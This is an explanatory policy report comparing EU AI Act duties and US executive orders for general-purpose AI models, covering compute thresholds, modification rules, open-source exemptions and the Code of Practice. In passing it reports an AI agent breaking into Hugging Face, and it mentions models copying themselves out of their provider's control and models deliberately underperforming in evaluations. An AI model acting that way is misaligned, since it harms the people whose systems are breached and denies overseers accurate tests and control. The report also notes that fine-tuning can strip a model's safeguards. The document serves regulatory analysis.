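# Gaps in the regulation of general-purpose AI models: the EU AI Act and US executive orders

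## General-purpose models and the two ways of regulating them

A general-purpose AI model can competently do many tasks, and companies can build it into many products. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini run on these models, as do software agents that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The European Union regulates the companies that make the models through a binding law, the Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act). The United States has no comparable federal law. Instead, presidents have issued executive orders to federal agencies, and the leading companies have made voluntary commitments to the White House, most recently in September 2026. It is unclear how far the EU law reaches and how firmly the authorities will enforce it. It is also unclear whether any federal measure in the United States binds the companies, and whether current policy will outlast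 the president who set it.

### The model and the products on top of it

The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a general-purpose AI model under the Act as one that displays "significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can be integrated into other systems or applications, however the company releases it. The definition excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market, meaning before first supplying them in the EU in the course of business. The page defines the provider as the company that develops the model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under its own name, whether or not it charges for the model.

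A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input such as a typed question into an output such as an answer. Someone has to add an interface before most people can use it. The result is an AI system, which the Act regulates separately from the model. The term "AI agent" has no legal definition, but the European Commission considers that an agent typically contains at least one general-purpose model and, because it usually has an interface, counts as an AI system. In July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for AI developers, as Soares reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). Under the Act, the agent was an AI system and the two models were its components.

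Thousands of products can use one model because training, the expensive part, happens only once. The provider then either sells access to the model over the internet or publishes its parameters for others to download. A bank can build a customer assistant without training a model itself. Its software adds the bank's instructions to the customer's question, sends both to the model, and shows the answer under the bank's own brand. A law firm or a games studio can use the same model in this way at the same time. The Act calls a company that builds a system on a model a "downstream provider". The model's maker can also be one, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT.

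This arrangement is the main reason to regulate models as well as products. If a model has a dangerous ability or a security flaw, every product that relies on it may inherit the problem, and the bank usually has neither the access nor the expertise to fix it. The Act's definition of systemic risk, the large-scale harm specific to the most capable models, requires that the harm can spread "at scale across the value chain". But a provider cannot foresee everything that thousands of customers will do with its model, so rules for the model cannot replace rules for the hospitals, employers or banks that use it.

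According to the European Commission, a handful of companies develop the models that currently carry systemic risk. *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) lists Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia as the signatories of the September 2026 commitments, which gives a fair idea of the American field. Amazon and Microsoft also make models, as do Mistral AI in France and Z.ai in China. The EU is thus regulating mostly foreign companies, while the US government, which has the most direct hold over them, has not legislated.

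To tell the most powerful models from the rest, EU law relies heavily on training compute, the total amount of arithmetic that went into training a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a single multiplication. During training a computer feeds the model small pieces of text (tokens), measures how badly the model predicts what comes next, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. For each token this takes roughly six operations per parameter, about two for the prediction and four for the correction. A common estimate is therefore

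training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens.

Training a model with one billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens of text takes about 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Commission's *General FAQ* likewise associates that figure with one-billion-parameter models and large datasets. The Commission's threshold for the most advanced models is a hundred times higher, at 10^25 FLOP, and training at that scale costs tens of millions of euros. Compute is an imperfect measure of ability, since better methods can produce a more capable model with the same amount, but it is useful to regulators because a company can estimate it before training starts. In the US, under an order of June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency instead decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking capabilities.

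### A regulation and an executive order

The AI Act is a regulation, a type of EU law. According to *European Union regulations*, a summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database, a regulation is binding in its entirety and applies directly in every member state. National parliaments need not pass laws to give it effect, as they must with an EU directive. A regulation can impose obligations on private parties, and individuals can rely on it in national courts. A company that offers a model across the EU therefore has one set of duties under the Act itself.

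An executive order is a written instruction from the US president to federal agencies, and it needs no vote in Congress. Neither the Constitution nor any statute gives a general definition of the term, as Richards notes in *Executive Orders* (2021), an introduction written for the Congressional Research Service. An order can still have the force of law if the president draws on a power that comes from the Constitution or that Congress has delegated. That power occasionally allows an order to bind a private company, but more often orders affect companies indirectly. The research service's *Presidential Directives* (2019) explains that an order usually tells officials how to run their agencies, and private citizens feel the effect when those officials change how they apply existing law.

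*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order published in the Federal Register in June 2026, directs officials and government bodies. It gave the secretaries of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security 60 days to design a voluntary framework for AI developers. Under the framework, a developer could give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Developers can stay out of the framework without breaking any rule, and the same section rules out any reading that would authorize a mandatory license for new models.

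### The AI Office, CAISI and Congress

The AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), supervises general-purpose models in the EU. In law the two are hard to separate, because the AI Act treats every reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission. The Office can demand documents, get access to a model to test it, and require a provider to reduce a risk. It can also impose fines and, in serious cases, have a model taken off the EU market. So far it prefers to hold talks with providers. The Commission, in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, calls these "technical compliance dialogues" a first tool of choice and reserves the formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. A Commission official told Soares in July 2026 that the Office had 145 staff, 38 of them in its AI safety team.

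The nearest US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests AI models by agreement with their developers. It cannot demand access to a model or fine anyone. It began as the US AI Safety Institute under President Joe Biden, and the department renamed it CAISI under President Donald Trump. The name changed again in the autumn of 2026, after Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Its official name on the website of NIST, the standards institute that houses it, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

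According to NIST, CAISI's tasks include running unclassified tests for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons, helping industry write voluntary standards, and representing US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. The Associated Press reports in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and that in November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

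Only Congress, the US federal legislature, can pass federal statutes, so it is the only federal body that can place lasting, general duties on AI companies. Its bills still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Congress can also write the substance of an executive order into law, and a later president cannot then cancel it alone. In October 2026 Congress was considering the FRONTIER Act, a bill with provisions on internal risk management, corporate governance and independent evaluation, as Crowell & Moring reported in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

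### Two timelines

The EU's dates come from a single law:

- 1 August 2024: The AI Act enters into force.
- 2 August 2025: Duties begin for providers of general-purpose models placed on the market from that day on. The AI Office cannot yet enforce them.
- 2 August 2026: The Commission gains its powers to investigate and fine these providers.
- 2 August 2027: Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 must generally comply as well.

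In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the main duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The amendment did not change the 2026 date for enforcement against model providers, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor site.

The main US dates belong to separate orders. Biden signed the one from 2023 and Trump the rest:

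- 30 October 2023: Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*.
- 23 January 2025: Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, in the Federal Register (2025).
- July 2025: *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*.
- December 2025: Executive Order 14365, which the Federal Register carries as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).
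- 2 June 2026: Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*.
- 29 September 2026: Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026).

The dates also show that an executive order can work faster than the AI Act. Two years passed between the Act's entry into force and the first day on which the Commission could fine a model provider, and providers of some older models have a third year. The June 2026 order gave agencies 30 days for most of its cybersecurity tasks and 60 for the framework with developers. A president can have officials working on a new danger within weeks, but the next president, or the same one, can reverse the instruction just as fast.

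### Four questions for finding a gap

Four questions help show where a rule on AI models falls short: what it covers, what it requires, how well it is enforced, and how long it is likely to last. Strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another. A strict duty achieves little if it does not apply to the company that matters, and a well-enforced one may not last beyond the next election.

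1. Whom does the rule cover? The AI Act's definition excludes models in research and development before they reach the market, so a powerful model that a company uses only in-house may escape the Act's duties.
2. What does it require? Under the June 2026 order a developer may show the US government a new model before release, but it may also decline.
3. Who enforces it? The Commission can fine a model provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, whereas the Trump administration had not said by early November how it would monitor the companies' September 2026 commitments.
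4. How easily can someone undo it? Biden's order of October 2023 lasted less than 15 months before Trump revoked it without a vote in Congress.

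## Which models the AI Act covers

A company has duties under the AI Act's chapter on models only if its model meets the legal definition of a general-purpose AI model, and it has further duties if the model carries systemic risk. Both classifications depend mainly on training compute. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold for general-purpose models at 10^23 FLOP, and the Act itself sets the threshold for systemic risk at 10^25 FLOP. These thresholds are easy to apply, but a capable model can fall below them.

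### The definition in Article 3(63)

The definition requires a model to be both general and competent. A model that attempts hundreds of tasks but fails at most of them does not qualify, and neither does one that excels at chess but can do nothing else. The text, which the European Commission reproduces on its website, mentions models that learn by "self-supervision at scale". Language models usually learn this way, by predicting the next piece of text, so nobody has to label the data. The word "including" comes before this phrase, so models that learn in other ways can also qualify.

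Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider places a model on the market when it first offers the model in the EU, whether through an online interface, as a download, on a customer's own servers, or inside a chatbot or phone app.

The Act applies to providers wherever they are based, so an American or Chinese company that supplies a model in the EU has the same basic duties as a French one. If the company supplies the model only to a customer outside the EU, and that customer then sells a product built on it in the EU, the company still counts as the provider unless it has clearly ruled out use of the model in the EU. If it has, the customer becomes the provider.

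The definition sets no numerical threshold for "significant generality", so a company cannot look up in the Act whether its model meets that standard.

### The 10^23 FLOP line

Under the guidelines it published on 18 July 2025, the Commission will generally regard a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can either generate language or produce images or video from text. Language includes speech and computer code. The Commission gives language special weight because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

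A model trained with 10^24 FLOP exceeds the compute threshold, but it does not count as general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech. The Commission reaches the same conclusion about a music generator. A model below the threshold can still count as general-purpose if it is unusually versatile.

To set the threshold, the Commission estimated the training compute of eight models with roughly one billion parameters. The estimates ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP and did not consistently rise with model size. A model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens fell below the threshold, while one with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens exceeded it. The consultation draft had set the threshold at 10^22 FLOP, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick. The Commission raised it after deciding that some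 of its earlier examples, which academic groups and non-profits had trained purely for research, did not represent the models the Act should cover.

The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act with final authority. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a provider that disagrees with them should expect to defend its reading. The 10^23 figure was still current in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act News* (2026) from the law firm Mayer Brown. That update dates the guidelines to 2026, but the European Commission's page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), confirms that they date from 2025.

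### When modifying a model makes a company its provider

Many companies fine-tune an existing model, meaning they train it further on their own data. The Act does not specify when such a company becomes the provider of a new model. According to the European Commission, this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold is fine-tuning compute equal to one third of the compute used to train the original model.

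Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. The standard estimate gives

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

A third of that is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, which the modifier would reach by training the whole model on another 5 trillion tokens. A firm that fine-tunes it on one billion tokens, a large collection of company documents, uses about 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP. It would have to use 5,000 times as much compute to become a provider under this test.

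If the modifier does not know how much compute was used to train the original model and cannot estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other. A modifier that exceeds the threshold only has to document its own changes and summarize the data it added, unless the original model carries systemic risk. In that case, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier must also notify the Commission and manage the risks.

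The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach the threshold of a third of the original model's compute. It made the threshold relative because adding the same amount of data to a larger model takes more compute, and it did not want to penalize people who work with small models. This reasonably spares thousands of ordinary businesses, but compute is a poor guide to how dangerous a modification is. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a study of how governments could regulate the use of AI as well as its training, finds that fine-tuning can remove a model's built-in safeguards. Teaching a model to stop refusing harmful requests need not add much knowledge, so it can take far less compute than the threshold.

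The wording about a "significant change" would let the Commission treat a small but dangerous modification as a new model, but the guidelines give no example of this. The Commission has at least looked for an alternative. It lists six reports from its Joint Research Centre, including one on classifying modified models by how their behavior changes (European Commission, 2025).

### How a model comes to carry systemic risk

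The stricter category covers models with "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The law presumes a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which carries the text as amended in July 2026. The Commission can also designate a model for this category if it finds that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact.

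The 70-billion-parameter model above is below this line. A model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens is well over it:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

The German trade article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* gives the same figure for Meta's Llama 3 405B and credits it to the Austrian regulator RTR. Whether a model crosses the threshold also depends on how much data it is trained on. The smaller model would cross it too if its developer trained it on about 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion.

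The formula suits standard language models that use all their parameters for every token. For other models, a provider can estimate compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed actually used. The European Commission assumes a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second for an Nvidia H100. At half that speed, 10,000 chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 23 days. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30 percent in either method, so a provider that estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP may be slightly over the threshold without having done anything wrong.

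A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Providers plan their compute in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate it before the main training run and to notify it then if the estimate is above the threshold. If the estimate is below the threshold, they must keep tracking compute, because later training by the same provider adds to the total.

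The provider can try to rebut the presumption by arguing, under the European Commission's *Article 52*, that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The burden of proof is on the provider, which might submit benchmark scores to show that the model is no longer near the frontier. It cannot rely on its safeguards, because the Commission still counts a controlled risk as a risk. The extra duties apply while the Commission considers the argument and end only if the Commission accepts it.

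Lawyers can dispute whether the presumption is enough to classify a model as having systemic risk. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that a model must have high-impact capabilities and also pose a systemic risk, which the Act defines separately. The European Commission classifies a model as soon as it has the capabilities, and the provider must then show that the risk is absent. The two readings would often lead to the same outcome, but they assign the burden of proof differently.

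Designation is meant to catch models that the compute test misses. The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, the Act's body of independent experts. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII. The first three are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the amount of training compute (SpringLex, *Annex XIII*, 2024). Others include the kinds of input and output a model handles and how widely people use it. A provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

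*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could use this power to designate ESM3, a model for designing proteins, partly because of its unusual inputs and outputs. Training ESM3 took about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold, but Article 51 does not make 10^25 FLOP a minimum. It is debatable whether ESM3 is a general-purpose model at all, since it fails the Commission's language test.

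A model that matches the most advanced models with less compute legally counts as having systemic risk as soon as it does so. But until the Commission adopts other triggers for notification, the guidelines recognize only those based on compute. The model's provider would therefore have the extra duties without having to tell the Commission that the model exists, and the Commission would need to find it by other means.

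### Compute as a stand-in for ability

Developers can make a capable model with little additional compute through distillation, which trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "parent". The Commission's method excludes the compute used to train the parent but includes the compute used to generate training data that the developer keeps private.

Suppose the 405-billion-parameter model generates 10 trillion tokens to train an 8-billion-parameter student. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so producing the tokens takes 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Training the student adds 4.8 × 10^23, for a total of 8.6 × 10^24. This is just under the threshold, although the student learned from a model that took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If the text is publicly accessible, only the 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP used to train the student counts.

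In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. An estimate based only on the original training text leaves out the compute used for this. The Commission's broader rule is that providers should count any compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including compute used for discarded training examples. On that reading, compute used for the attempts counts, but compute used to train a separate scoring model does not.

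So the law's count of training operations can include heavy reinforcement learning if the company keeps good records. But if this kind of training adds more ability per operation than training on more text does, the count will still understate what the model can do.

The threshold does not count computing done when the model is used, though a model may perform better when it writes out a long chain of reasoning, or when software samples many answers and picks the best. Ansari gives the example of an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10^24 in one that uses more computing per question. These figures are illustrative, not measured. A fixed training threshold can therefore miss an important source of ability, especially since the customer may decide how much computing to buy after the model is on the market.

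Ansari also cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on other ways to stay below a threshold, such as reusing parts of existing models. The Commission has partly prevented this by requiring developers who merge models, or start from another model's parameters, to include the compute used to create the original models in their total.

There is still a good case for keeping a compute threshold, because companies can estimate compute before training starts, which lets regulators act early. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that tests for dangerous abilities can miss dangers that nobody has thought to test for. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, supports using compute for now because companies already track it for other purposes. It notes that models quickly reach top scores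 on existing benchmarks and that no standard way of testing exists. It also proposes giving companies an alternative test based on capabilities.

Ansari likewise considers training compute useful as a first screen, but holds that it does not determine capability at the frontier. The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy". Its guidelines list the compute of eight models without test scores, so the list cannot show how closely compute and scores are related. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), neither the EU nor the US has established an independent technical means of verifying that developers report their training compute accurately.

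The 10^25 FLOP threshold is also becoming outdated, since a model that was among the best in 2023 may now be ordinary. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, and that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. By April 2026, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months, and the Commission had not committed to an update. The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, which does not require reopening the whole law. The threshold is still 10^25 FLOP in the amended text of July 2026.

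Raising the compute threshold would free some older models from duties that no longer suit them, but it would also let more distilled models and models that rely on computing at the time of use fall below it. The Commission's power to designate models would then matter more. In February 2026, however, the Commission made its review of the threshold a priority for the year and dropped the criteria for systemic risk from its priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The Commission can still designate models, but it has given less priority to the rules that would make its designations predictable.

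### Open-source models and older models

The Act does not require providers to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on their model if they publish the model for anyone to download under a free and open-source license. Such providers also don't have to appoint a representative in the EU if they are based outside it. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, because releasing a model's parameters reveals little about the data used to train it.

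The conditions are strict. Anyone must be free to obtain, use, change and redistribute the model, and the provider must publish its parameters, its architecture and information on how to use it. The European Commission rules out licenses that forbid commercial use or require very large users to seek separate permission, but it accepts proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses. The provider may not charge for the model, show advertisements on the only site that hosts it, or demand users' personal data in return, unless the data is needed for security. The provider may sell optional support.

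The exemption for open models ends if the model carries systemic risk. This limit is sensible, but it makes the accuracy of the compute test matter more for open models than for closed ones. Anyone can download a capable open model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP and remove its safeguards by fine-tuning. Unless the Commission designates the model as a systemic risk, its original developer has no systemic-risk duties under the Act, and the person who modified it usually has no duties as a provider.

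Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and they need not retrain a model if that is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden. The Commission applies the 2027 deadline to a model's whole lifecycle, which starts with the main training run and includes the provider's later improvements. A company can therefore release a substantially better version of an old model in 2026 and still have until August 2027 to comply, as long as the new version builds on the same training run.

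### A hiring tool and the Digital Omnibus

Suppose a software firm builds a tool that ranks job applicants, using another company's 70-billion-parameter model. The model's developer is the provider of a general-purpose AI model, while the firm is the provider of an AI system, and the firm's duties depend on what the tool is for. If the developer placed the model on the market after 2 August 2025, the developer's duties already apply, but the main duties for the hiring tool do not yet apply.

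The reason is the Digital Omnibus, formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the EU published it on 24 July 2026 and that it took effect three days later. The regulation postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems, the Act's term for systems in sensitive areas such as employment, education and policing, and for AI safety components in regulated products. Lawmakers wanted time to finish the technical standards for compliance. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent reference page, says the delay is 16 months for the sensitive uses and 12 months for the products, and that the amendment withdrew nothing already in force.

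| Who has the duty | What the duty concerns | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a model marketed since 2 August 2025 | Documentation, copyright and training data; risk management if the model carries systemic risk | Already in force |
| Provider of an older model | The same | 2 August 2027 |
| Provider of a new chatbot that interviews applicants | Telling people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
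| Provider of a tool that ranks applicants | Requirements for high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |
| Provider of an AI safety component in a regulated product, such as a medical device | Requirements for high-risk systems | 2 August 2028 |

Only some of the tools a personnel department uses are high-risk. According to Mayer Brown's summary of draft guidance from May 2026, a ranking tool is high-risk if its scores are the main basis for a decision, but a tool that only finds discriminatory wording in a job advertisement is not. Software that writes a job description from qualifications a person has chosen may be exempt, but it becomes high-risk if it chooses the qualifications itself. A company that markets a system for almost any purpose, without excluding high-risk uses, should expect the authorities to treat the system as high-risk.

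The high-risk duties generally apply to systems already in service by December 2027 only if their design later changes significantly. A firm that launches its ranking tool in 2026 and leaves it largely unchanged could therefore avoid them even after that date. In the meantime, the model's developer must give the firm information about the model, but the developer's duties do not require anyone to check whether the finished tool ranks applicants fairly.

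The Omnibus also tightened the law by banning AI systems for creating child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It gave providers until 2 December 2026 to comply. It did not change the compute thresholds or the procedure for classifying models.

### Incidents below the systemic-risk line

Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents. The duty covers deaths; serious damage to health, property or the environment; irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The European Commission also includes serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of a model's parameters or a model copying itself out of the provider's control. The Act has no equivalent duty for providers of other general-purpose models.

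In the hiring example, a fault in the model might cause the tool to reject applicants unlawfully because of their ethnic origin, which could meet the definition of a serious incident. But the model took only 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so its developer would not have to report the fault to the AI Office, even if it also affected dozens of other products. The Act has separate incident rules for providers of high-risk systems, but the hiring firm's high-risk duties do not begin until December 2027.

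A developer whose model is below the threshold can still volunteer to follow the safety commitments in the Code of Practice, the EU document that helps providers show compliance. The Commission can also designate a particular model, and the reporting duty then starts when it informs the provider. But the Commission must first learn that something is wrong, and the most direct way would be a report from the developer.

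## What providers must do, and how much is left to them

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document how it made the model, tell the companies that build on it what it can do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers from outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. If the model carries systemic risk, the provider must also test it, manage its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The Act lists these duties in a few paragraphs, and most of the detail is in the Code of Practice, which is voluntary. Under the Code, each company sets its own limit on acceptable risk.

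### Duties of every provider

The European Commission's *Article 53* page gives the current text of the first four duties, and the fifth is in Article 54. As the previous section explained, providers of open-source models without systemic risk have to produce only the copyright policy and the training summary.

| Duty | Contents | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | How the provider trained and tested the model, and the results | The AI Office and national authorities, on request |
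| Information for downstream providers | What the model can and cannot do, and how to integrate it | Companies that build on the model |
| Copyright policy | How the provider complies with EU copyright law | No duty to publish |
| Summary of training content | The kinds and sources of training data | Anyone |
| EU representative | A written mandate to deal with the authorities | The AI Office, on request |

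The technical documentation is the most detailed document. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, it includes the compute used in training, the training time and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. The provider must keep it up to date but has to submit it only if an authority asks, and the authority must protect any trade secrets in it.

A bank that builds a customer assistant on someone else's model receives a different document, which under *Annex XII* must include at least the tasks the provider intended the model for, the acceptable-use policy, the release date and how the model connects to other software. The provider can protect its trade secrets here too, so the bank may learn the model's limits without learning much about how the provider made it. If the bank thinks the provider has broken the rules, it can complain to the European Commission through a channel the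 Commission describes in *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The bank has to identify itself and give reasons, which may deter a company that depends on the provider.

The copyright policy mainly concerns opt-outs. EU law generally lets companies copy works for computer analysis if they have lawful access to them, unless the rights holder has opted out, for instance with a machine-readable notice on a website. Providers must find and respect these opt-outs, using state-of-the-art technology where necessary.

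The AI Office published a six-page form for the training summary in July 2025. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes its three parts. The first identifies the provider and the model and gives the broad types of data. The second covers the sources: public datasets, private datasets, material scraped from websites, data from users, synthetic data made by other models, and anything else. The third describes how the provider dealt with copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content. The summary is meant to help authors and others exercise their rights, but according to the Act's preamble it should be "generally comprehensive" rather than technically detailed.

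Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act with the July 2026 changes marked, lists all the tasks of the EU representative that a provider appoints. The representative must check that the provider has drawn up its technical documentation and met its other duties, and must keep a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model reaches the market. If it has reason to think that the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why, so the office could learn of a problem from the provider's own appointee.

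### Extra duties for models with systemic risk

Article 55 adds four duties for the most capable models:

- The provider must evaluate the model with standardized methods that reflect the state of the art. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm, for example by tricking it into explaining how to build a weapon.
- It must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, its release or its use.
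- It must record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible remedies.
- It must adequately protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack.

The article does not list tests, define a passing result or set a deadline in days. A company that reads only the Act therefore knows that it must reduce systemic risk, but not by how much.

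### The Code of Practice and its signatories

Independent experts wrote the Code with input from companies, civil society and others, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers, while the third, on safety and security, applies only to providers of models with systemic risk.

The Transparency chapter offers a standard form for documenting a model. Under the Copyright chapter, signatories take steps that Article 53 does not spell out. They use technical safeguards to stop a model from reproducing protected training content, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, and they forbid infringing uses in their terms. Open-source developers can instead warn users in the model's documentation. Kennedys, another law firm, explains that signatories must also give rights holders a contact point for complaints.

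The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance. That helps signatories, but following the Code does not conclusively prove that a company has met its legal duties. By contrast, once European technical standards exist, a provider that meets them will be legally presumed to comply. Article 53 allows providers to rely on a code only until such a standard is available.

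Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code. In September 2026 the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed all of it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta declined to sign. Nvidia, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai were not on the list either. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a ranking of developers by how much they disclose, noted that none of the companies it covered outside Europe and the United States had signed any part.

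Companies that have not signed the full Code of Practice still have the same duties under the Act. They must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", which it then assesses. xAI must do this for transparency and copyright. The Act does not define "adequate", so these companies must make their case without knowing what the Commission will accept. Bertuzzi reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Signatories also have a seat in a task force under the AI Office, which will coordinate guidance on the Code and first met in January 2026, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice*.

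### One model's path through the Safety and Security chapter

Suppose a company that has signed the Code is developing a model for writing software, and training will take 5 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the threshold for systemic risk. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) sets out the process the company must follow.

The developer first writes a framework, a general description of how it will manage risk in all its models. The framework covers what level of risk the developer considers unacceptable, what it will do as a model approaches that level, and who in the company is responsible. The developer also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk its models have reached so far. It must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model will cross the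 compute threshold, and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. Since developers should normally notify the Commission before the main training run, the office may have the framework months before the model comes out.

**Naming the risks.** Four risks are compulsory for every model:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks;
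- loss of human control over the model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The developer must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to critical infrastructure or democratic processes. For each risk, it writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. One scenario for this model might be that criminals use it to break into hospital networks.

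The developer gathers outside evidence, tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe each harm is. The testers must try to bring out everything the model can do, with at least the skill and tools of a real attacker, and must guard against the model deliberately underperforming. The chapter treats 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations. The result can be a number or a label such as "moderate".

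The developer defines tiers of risk based on what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and they must include at least one that the model has not yet reached. Suppose the developer builds ten simulated company networks and decides that a model able to break into five of them unaided is too dangerous for general release. It must leave a safety margin in case its tests missed something, so it might set its limit at four. The developer can then judge the risk acceptable if the model breaks into two networks, but if it breaks into four, the developer must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and assess it again. These numbers are hypothetical. In practice, the developer chooses the test, the threshold and the margin, and must justify all three.

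**Outside evaluation.** Independent experts also test the model, unless one of two exceptions applies. They must not depend financially on the developer, but the developer chooses them and explains its choice to the AI Office. After release, the developer must also give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. It must not retaliate against them for publishing their findings, and can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

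**Security.** The developer must protect the model's parameters, until it releases or deletes them, against insiders and outside groups without state backing. The chapter describes such a group as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. The developer must also consider other attackers it expects, possibly including governments, but the chapter does not specify how strong a defense against a government must be. No security commitment applies if the model is less capable than one that anyone can already download.

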